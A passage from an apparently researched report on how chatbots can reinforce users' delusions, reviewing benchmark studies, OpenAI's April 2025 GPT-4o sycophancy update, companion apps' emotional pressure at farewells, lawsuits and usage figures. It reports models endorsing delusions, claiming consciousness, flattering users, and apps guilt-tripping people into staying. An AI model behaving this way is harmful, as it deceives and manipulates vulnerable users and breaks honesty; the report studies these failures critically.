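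The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half on ChatGPT's website. Another model, Kimi K2, played users with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it also suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website, but the difference was smaller. Tests through the API can therefore overstate or understate how harmfully a chatbot behaves on its website.

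Results also depended on the date of the test. In August 2025, GPT-5's harmful behaviour through the API was roughly ten times as intense as its helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same.

On the website, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different times. GPT-4o suggested it most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. The decline in GPT-4o is a clear example of a safeguard weakening, because a user whose delusion is growing needs help most towards the end. But each version had only 14 conversations, and the human graders agreed only moderately.

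### When a longer history makes a chatbot safer

A long conversation history does not make every chatbot worse. Nicholls, Morrin and colleagues created a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-5 wrote the chatbot's replies. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be developing consciousness.

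The researchers sent test messages to five models with none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all of it as context. In one message, for example, Lee proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another he proposed to cut off his family. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety on scales from 0 to 3.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history. It denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" when it had the full conversation. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the first message, when it advised a user who feared his reflection to drive an iron nail through the mirror.

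Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had low risk scores overall, and their replies became safer when they had more conversation history. The safer models often used the relationship that had developed during the conversation. They took responsibility for earlier mistakes so that a change of direction would not feel like a betrayal.

This seems to conflict with DelusionEval, where more context made GPT-5.4 less protective. The test messages may explain part of the difference. Lee's messages were alarming on their own, and the longer history added evidence that he was ill. Many of the real messages in DelusionEval were ambiguous, so the history could make them seem normal. Nicholls and colleagues also used a single conversation and usually collected one reply to each message, so their result may depend on Lee's particular story.

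### Recognising a slow decline

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested whether models detect a gradual change. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day. The user first mentions stress from remote work and asks whether companies track his data. He then sleeps badly and feels watched, and by day 10 he asks whether someone is targeting people like him. Over the next three days, he begins to suspect that the same influence is shaping what his friends, colleagues and family say. Psychology students judged when each model began to treat the messages as a possible mental health problem.

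| Models | First treated it as a possible mental health problem | Days on which they suggested using the chatbot less or stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Days 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | None |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1; GPT-4o; Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4; DeepSeek-V3; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | None |

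The two GPT-5.1 models identified the problem but kept offering the user their own help. These offers could keep someone in the conversation even while the chatbot correctly describes what is wrong. The four models that never identified the problem responded to the user's decline by becoming more supportive.

Sterna and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted too soon, on day 3, when the user had mentioned only a bad night and thoughts of being watched. Someone with a passing worry might need reassurance more than a referral. The test cannot show which reply would have worked better, because the user's scripted messages stayed the same whatever the chatbot wrote.

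### What made the replies safer

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tried telling the chatbot how delusional the user sounded. They built simulated users from the Reddit posts of 1,166 people who often wrote in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. For comparison, they built others from the posts of people who wrote about subjects such as cooking and engineering. Each simulated user then had a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5 or one of two small open models. A classifier called DelusionScore rated the language in each message from 0 to 1.

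Scores rose during the first group's conversations and stayed level or fell in the comparison group's. The paper reports an average increase of 233 per cent over the comparison group, but this is hard to interpret because the first group's average score was only about twice as high (with GPT-5, 0.75 compared with 0.37). When the researchers gave the chatbot the score of the user's latest message before each reply, the trend reversed. With GPT-5, the score went from rising by 0.021 a turn to falling by 0.019.

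The change in the trend is more informative than the difference between the groups. The researchers trained the classifier on posts from the same kinds of forum, so it may partly detect the topic. A simulated user imitating posts about unreality is also likely to keep writing about it. The result is about language and cannot show whether anyone's belief would grow stronger or weaker.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, generated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each between six chatbots and simulated users based on reported cases. To separate the effects of delusion from those of distress, they created two equally distressed versions of each user, only one of which had a delusion. In the delusional conversations, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of replies, compared with 41 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 53 to 61 per cent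 for three smaller open models.

The weaker models could recognise that the user was suffering. When the researchers asked them to rate the user's distress, they gave similar ratings whether or not the conversation included the delusion, but they responded to the distress differently. In the final phase, when users mentioned harming themselves or others, the small model OLMo 3 directed them to help in 37.2 per cent of its replies when the delusion was absent and 8.3 per cent when it was present.

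Comforting the user did not explain this difference. In delusional conversations, the longer a model had gone along with the user's premises, the less likely it was to step in, whereas in conversations about ordinary distress it became slightly more likely to step in. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes the next one harder to question. The evidence is correlational, but it fits the finding in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that a chatbot's earlier replies have a lasting influence on what it writes next.

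The researchers then tried several remedies on the four open models.

- Asking the model to assess the user's distress before replying made it more likely to suggest help, but did not stop it from supporting delusions.
- Asking it to assess whether the user was delusional, and to write itself advice on how to respond, was the only remedy that significantly reduced support for delusions.
- A standing instruction to put safety first increased suggestions of help, but its effect on support for delusions was uncertain.
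- Asking it to summarise the conversation first made it less likely to suggest help, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion.

The successful remedy depends on detecting the delusion, and the models that most needed the remedy were bad at this. OLMo 3 missed 80 per cent of delusional messages, while the smaller Llama 3.1 wrongly flagged 62 per cent of messages that showed distress but no delusion. The result for summaries could also matter for memory features if they summarise a delusion and carry it into a new conversation, but the study did not test memory.

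### Simulated users and real transcripts

Researchers can run the same conversation with simulated users thousands of times and change one thing, as Aquilina and colleagues did when they varied the delusion. But simulated users follow their instructions and often move faster than people do. *The Psychogenic Machine* has its user raise deeper personal topics by turns 4 to 6 and hold hardened, grandiose beliefs by turns 7 to 9, whereas the Danish student's illness developed over weeks. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user kept sending messages while supposedly riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, and ChatGPT replied as if this were normal.

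Both kinds of test included Claude Haiku 4.5. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, it wrote all of the chatbot's replies and rarely supported a delusion. In DelusionEval, it continued conversations containing another chatbot's replies, and 11.9 per cent of its own replies endorsed a delusion, while 24.2 per cent claimed or implied sentience. The scoring differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a model that seldom starts a delusional spiral may still continue one. This could happen when a user pastes an old conversation into a new chatbot, or when a company replaces the model during a long conversation.

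The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover models released since August 2026. None of the tests begins with a long period of practical use. The simulations by Aquilina and colleagues open with two to four casual turns, and DelusionEval uses passages chosen because they contain harmful behaviour. Researchers could replay complete logs from the first practical request to find out whether months of ordinary tasks make a chatbot more or less likely to accept a strange idea later.

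## Company records and product audits

Tests show how a chatbot replies, but not what its developer intended. Morrin's group attributed the later steps of the progression to a design that maximises engagement, which could mean three things. A company may want people to spend as much time as possible with its chatbot. It may train the chatbot on users' approval and get more use as a side effect. Or a feature, such as a plea to stay when the user says goodbye, may prolong use whatever the company intended. Most of the evidence about companies' aims concerns OpenAI, which published an account of an update that went wrong and whose employees talked to reporters.

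### Time spent and return visits

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention, most fully in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also gives a commercial reason, that people who get real help will want to keep subscribing. But it acknowledges in the same statement that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

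*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues asked why usage mattered, because until then OpenAI had judged its work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure.

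In October 2025, Turley told all staff that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure yet and declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, the message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's aim was "healthy engagement".

None of this contradicts the denial about time spent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no target for minutes or messages, and a target for daily users does not directly reward very long sessions. At the height of his spiral, Allan Brooks would have counted as one daily user, and so would someone who asked for a single recipe. But return visits are also a form of engagement, and OpenAI set out to increase them. A person who comes back because a spreadsheet formula worked is counted the same way as one who comes back because they cannot stop.

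### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest evidence about training on approval comes from an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that the model not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

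According to the post-mortem, OpenAI scores a model's replies in training using several reward signals, including users' approval and whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The model's behaviour therefore depends on how much weight each signal has.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

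An invented example shows how this can happen. OpenAI has not published the real weights. Suppose the main signals slightly favour an accurate reply, but users much prefer a flattering one.

| Reply | Main signals | Users' thumbs | Total if thumbs count for 10% | Total if thumbs count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

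Raising the weight shifts training from favouring the accurate reply to favouring the flattering one, even though both replies are unchanged and nobody decided that the model should flatter.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and says the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could hold up a launch measured sycophancy. The company had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its launch process. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

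Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to this version, which staff called HH. The post-mortem doesn't mention this. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too much.

Together, the two accounts distinguish how the model was trained from how OpenAI chose which version to release. Thumbs-up data measure approval, and neither account describes a reward signal that counted return visits or time spent. But OpenAI chose between several candidate versions partly by how users responded, and the post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among the things the company compares in A/B tests. Choosing the version that people return to most can make a chatbot more habit-forming even if its training never rewarded return visits. The update is therefore good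 evidence that training on approval can unintentionally produce sycophancy, and weaker evidence that the wish for frequent use helped a sycophantic version get released.

OpenAI's response fits the explanation that it had made a mistake. Many users complained as soon as the update came out. The company changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring an earlier version the next day. The complaints also show that some users dislike flattery when they notice it.

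OpenAI said the restored version, which staff called GG, gave more balanced replies. But GG was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG to preserve improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May, a week after the withdrawal began. The withdrawn update therefore cannot explain his spiral, although the sycophancy it exposed may.

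Some OpenAI staff had foreseen the risk of dependence years earlier. In 2020, Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account is evidence that OpenAI had been warned, but not that it wanted people to become dependent.

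OpenAI says it was slower to recognise how people's use of ChatGPT was changing. In the post-mortem, it writes that people had begun using the chatbot for "deeply personal advice" to an extent it had not seen even a year before, and that such use had not been a primary focus. Its tests had been designed largely for other uses. The change it describes matches the broadening of use that Karnam and colleagues found in donated chat histories, but OpenAI gives only a general impression, without figures.

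### Warmth and accuracy

A company may also make a chatbot more agreeable when it is only trying to make it pleasant. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbot's replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, making the style warmer but keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs and compared each with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

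The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average across models and tasks was 7.4 points, ranging from 4.9 on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The gap grew when the researchers added a personal remark or a wrong belief to the question.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
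|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.8 |
| The question and a statement that the user felt sad | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Further tests make warmth the likely cause. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. All but one small warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests just as often. A company that relied on those standard tests could miss the problem, much as OpenAI missed sycophancy in April.

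These findings suggest that a warm chatbot could become less reliable when the talk moves from spreadsheets to the user's own life, because the user is then more likely to send sad or mistaken messages, which warm models handle least reliably. However, Ibrahim and colleagues tested answers to single questions with known answers, not long conversations about a user's theory or relationship. Companies also do not publish how they train for warmth, and they may correct for the loss of accuracy. When the researchers only instructed two models to be warm, the effect was smaller and less consistent.

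### Emotional pressure at goodbye

Companion apps provide the best evidence that particular features can prolong use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent one of a set of goodbye messages and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times with each app, or 1,200 times in all.

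Five of the apps used some form of emotional pressure in 37.4 per cent of their replies to farewells. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for mental well-being and never used emotional pressure. Including it lowers the overall rate to about 31 per cent. The researchers scripted the farewells, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

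To measure the effect on people, the researchers built a companion on GPT-4, had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes, and then told them to say goodbye. The companion answered either neutrally or with one of five kinds of pressure taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

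| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to tell the user | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm or forbids them to go | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
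| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

A few of the apps' replies simply ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiments did not test.

Every kind of pressure kept people in the conversation longer. The promise of something more to say made them curious, while several of the other replies worked partly by making them angry, which led them to send short retorts. Many stayed out of politeness; enjoyment was not the reason. In 75 per cent of the 250 conversations where the participant replied, they said again that they wanted to leave. The most effective tactic was also one of the least resented, so a company that looked only at complaints would probably keep using it.

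The headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement makes the effect sound larger than it was, because it counts messages, and people sent almost none after a neutral goodbye. The largest difference in time was 82 seconds. Participants had also been told to say goodbye, so many may have had no pressing reason to leave. Nobody measured whether they came back the next day or found it harder to stop after months of such replies. The promise of something more to say was just as effective after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so that tactic does not depend on an established relationship.

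De Freitas and colleagues also do not know what caused the replies. A developer may have written instructions to keep users talking, training may have favoured replies that kept them talking, or the model may have imitated clingy characters from fiction. Users create most of Character.ai's characters, and a dramatic one may refuse to let anyone leave because that is its role. The companies benefit from longer use because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and in some cases advertising, but the audit cannot show that they planned the replies.

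The audit also does not show that ChatGPT and other general assistants behave this way, because the researchers deliberately left them out. This omission matters more than the exact rates for companion apps, since most of the reported cases of fixation after practical use involved ChatGPT. The experiment does show that the tactics work on ordinary adults, so they would probably also work in a general assistant that used them.

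### Follow-up offers and memory

A general assistant has a milder way to keep a conversation going: ending a reply with a question or an offer. OpenAI's own team noticed this kind of eagerness in HH. Users in the donated ChatGPT histories took up the chatbot's suggestions far more often over the years, though many of those suggestions were useful. Offering to turn a recipe into a shopping list helps the user finish a task sooner, but developing a user's theory of time into a research programme has no natural end, and an offer to do so resembles the companion's promise of one more thing to say. A company could measure the effect by removing closing offers for a random group of users, then comparing how long they stayed and how they rated the help with the results for other users.

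Memory gives users another reason to return, because they don't have to explain their history again. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had little effect on attachment over a month. The evidence against memory comes mostly from individual users whose themes carried over from one conversation to the next.

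### When other support is missing

People may also stay with a chatbot because they have no better option. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 US adults who used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight kept diaries for four weeks, and some took part in focus groups or final interviews. Most had first used the chatbot for work, school or planning, and moved towards personal matters so gradually that many did not notice. One participant, who noticed only after a conversation left them upset, said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening."

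Practical use also turned personal in this account, but for a different reason. The participants described therapy they could not afford, long waiting lists, and friends they did not want to burden. One had stopped seeing a therapist because of the cost. Another, who worked remotely and met few people, relied on Claude as a "pseudo friend". Trust built on earlier tasks may have made the participants willing to confide in the chatbot, but they needed a confidant because other support was hard to get or ask for.

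Vecchione and colleagues found that participants often kept using chatbots even after recognising risks such as dependency and one-sided validation. They also valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged. For someone in this position, a less engaging chatbot could reduce the harm but also remove some of the only support available.

The paper's title uses the term "engagement-optimized," a claim about design that interviews with users cannot establish. Users can describe constant availability, validation and the lack of a natural stopping point, but not why a company built the product that way. The study also recruited people who already used chatbots for support, so it cannot show how many people who use them for practical tasks later turn to them for support. It examined reliance and attachment and did not test for delusion.

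### Break reminders and the laws that require them

OpenAI began showing break reminders in ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. During a long session, users see a message that they have been chatting for a while and are asked whether it is a good time for a break. In the version OpenAI published, the two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so neither is labelled as a way to end the session. The company promised to adjust when and how the reminders appear, but released no results with the announcement.

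A reminder could help someone who has lost track of time. It seems less likely to stop someone who believes their work is urgent, as Brooks did when he was warning government agencies, because that person already knows how long they have been chatting. OpenAI could test this, since it controls who receives a reminder and can see whether they stop, how soon they return and whether they resume the same theme.

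Two American states require companion chatbots to give users reminders. New York's law, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break, but only for users the operator knows are minors. Both laws also require a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

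Brooks averaged 14 hours a day, so a notice every three hours would have appeared about four times a day. Being told that he was talking to software might not have helped, because he already knew that, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments an AI label did not make advice less persuasive. Disclosure seems better suited to users who come to believe that a companion is a person. The laws also focus on companionship, while many of the cases that began with practical tasks involved general assistants, which fit the legal definitions less well.

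### Safer models and the end of GPT-4o

Changing the model affects every reply, even if the user never decides to stop. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. A further update in October was meant to make it better at recognising distress. A Stanford laboratory led by Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who had read Brooks's chats, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Researchers at MIT also found an improvement, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to users who said they felt addicted to chatbots.

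Later benchmarks confirm that newer OpenAI models support delusions less often. This is evidence of better replies, but it does not show that fewer people become fixated, because users want different things from a chatbot and can switch to another one.

Many users did not want the safer model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), but only for paying subscribers. In October 2025, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Users could then choose a friendlier personality. The same month, Turley told staff in a "Code Orange" message that the safer version was not connecting with users.

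This is the best evidence that commercial pressure can work against safety even when a company does not aim to increase the time people spend with its chatbot. OpenAI had made a model that validated people less, and after some customers objected, it restored part of what they missed. A company that took its customers' wishes seriously would do the same, and a warmer tone need not bring back the support for delusions. But Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that warmth and support for delusions are hard to separate.

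OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its notice, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer versions now offered the warmth people had asked for. The percentage probably understates demand, because people on free accounts could not choose the model. Some users had grown attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). As the date approached, others began building their own versions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The model stayed available to software developers through OpenAI's API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

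Withdrawing GPT-4o in February 2026 may have caused emotionally dependent users the distress it was supposed to prevent. A sudden withdrawal ends a particular relationship without changing the loneliness or habits that sustained it. It could still have helped some people. Surveying the remaining users before the withdrawal and again some months later could have shown how many recovered, moved to another chatbot or got worse.

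### Lawsuits over design

Courts may eventually obtain better evidence about companies' aims than researchers can. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenage boy, four of whom had died by suicide. The central allegation, according to a summary of an Associated Press report on the Japanese website Remember Who Did What, is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

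In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

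The eight complaints come from the same lawyers and share long identical passages, so they are not eight separate investigations, and their claims remain allegations. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no system can be perfect but that it had built protections for young people that many competitors lack. The company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August 2026, and asked for industry-wide rules.

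One of the private suits filed the same day alleges a similar progression, although it ended in suicide rather than in one of the three outcomes researchers usually describe. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports the family's claim that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT allegedly took on the role of a philosophy mentor, raised existential ideas he had not asked about, and made dark statements designed to deepen engagement. He died in April 2026, two months after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT.

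The theories leave open whether the user or the chatbot introduces the new subject. In this account, the boy mentioned the book and the chatbot led the conversation from there. If the chat log supports the account, it would be evidence on that question. The log could show the order of the messages, but proof that anyone designed them to deepen engagement would have to come from OpenAI's instructions, training data or internal discussions.

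The San Francisco Focal counted 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco by 1 December 2026. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict liability for defective products would not apply. The families suing the company argue that ChatGPT is a product and that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that OpenAI intended to keep people talking, so a verdict for them could leave the company's aims unresolved.

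## How many users are affected

How common the progression is depends on what share of practical users move on to personal or philosophical talk, and what share of those people then come to harm. AI companies hold much of the data needed to estimate both. But they have mostly published counts of messages or conversations, which show little about how many people were involved or how their use began.

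### The growth of non-work use

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used a language model to classify one message from each. Six of the seven authors held positions at OpenAI. The share of messages on consumer accounts that were unrelated to paid work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Other uses grew faster than work, but people had not given up practical tasks. Work messages more than tripled over the same period, from 213 million to 716 million a day.

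Most non-work use is not personal in the sense relevant to this report. The classifier's example of a non-work message is "does ice reduce pimples?" A breakdown by purpose shows that little of the total use was openly personal.

| Purpose | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | About 29% throughout |
| Writing, editing and translation | 36% in July 2024, 24% a year later |
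| Seeking information | 14%, then 24% |
| Technical help | 12%, then about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2%, then just over 7% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% over the whole period |
| Games and role play | 0.4% over the whole period |

At June 2025 volume, 1.9 per cent would still be about 50 million messages a day. The category also misses some of the conversations that lead to fixation. Each message went into only one category, so Allan Brooks's first question about pi would probably have counted as tutoring. The researchers found a larger change when they classified messages by intent. The share in which people expressed views or feelings, without asking for information or setting a task, rose from just under 8 to 13.8 per cent in a year.

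The share of ChatGPT use that was for work kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the decline continued into the first quarter of 2026. But practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion users.

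These figures may exaggerate the shift away from work, because they exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If a programmer moves their work to Codex and keeps asking ChatGPT for recipes, their personal account will look less work-related even though their habits have hardly changed.

### Following the same users

Chatterji and colleagues also grouped users by when they signed up. Most of the fall in the work share came from changes within these groups rather than from new kinds of users joining. Changes in the product, or in what people generally thought it was for, would explain the pattern better than practical users moving on to other things the longer they used ChatGPT. Each new group started with a higher non-work share than the one before, and the earliest users stayed close to the average for everyone. If length of use drove the change, the earliest users' non-work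 share should have been well above that average.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows the same people from their first use, using a 0.1 per cent sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50 per cent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it cannot fall even if their current use narrows. This may be why it seems to conflict with the Copilot study, which also followed new users but found that they discussed fewer subjects over time.

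OpenAI sorted the messages into 53 categories but reported only how many each person had tried, not which came first, so the results don't show how often users move from practical to personal use. The company could calculate that rate from the same records. It could also check whether users whose later messages show signs of delusion or attachment started with different topics from other users.

### Personal conversations and the people who have them

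Anthropic searched about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot for personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs, which it calls affective use. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that these made up 2.9 per cent of conversations. Most were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations.

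OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents the month-long randomised trial alongside an analysis of ChatGPT by Phang and colleagues. According to Anthropic, that analysis also found little emotional use. Such use was more common in spoken conversations.

A later Anthropic analysis, described in the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, found that about 6 per cent of a million Claude conversations sought personal advice. It used a different definition, so the figure does not show that personal use doubled. More than half of these conversations concerned health or careers. Only 12 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent of all conversations, concerned relationships.

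Personal conversations can be a small share of all conversations even if many users have them. If every user had 100 conversations a year and three were personal, only 3 per cent of conversations would be personal, but every user would have had some. In the donated ChatGPT histories, most participants treated ChatGPT as a companion at some point in a month, but did so in less than a tenth of their turns. In surveys cited by Diel and colleagues, between 24 and 48.7 per cent of users had turned to language models for mental health.

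Personal use at some point is therefore probably common, but few people use a general assistant mainly for personal purposes. These figures don't measure how many of these users began with practical tasks.

Anthropic noticed that long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, even though the person had come for something else. It did not report how often this happened. Its study had no data on individual users over time and did not cover delusions or extreme use.

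### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of users show possible signs of a serious problem in a given week. The table lists these percentages and the number of people each represents if there are 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

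| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and almost 3 million. The figures are easy to confuse. For example, Diel and colleagues write that about 0.15 per cent of users show severe distress "including suicidal ideation and delusion", but that percentage covers only suicidal planning.

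OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 people is based on signs of illness in what users wrote, whatever the cause, so it is not a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. In the company's example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, a delusion with no obvious connection to chatbots. The estimate could include someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and mentions their voices to ChatGPT, or someone who first opened the app during a manic episode. It does not include how each person's use began, so it cannot show how many moved from practical tasks to fixation.

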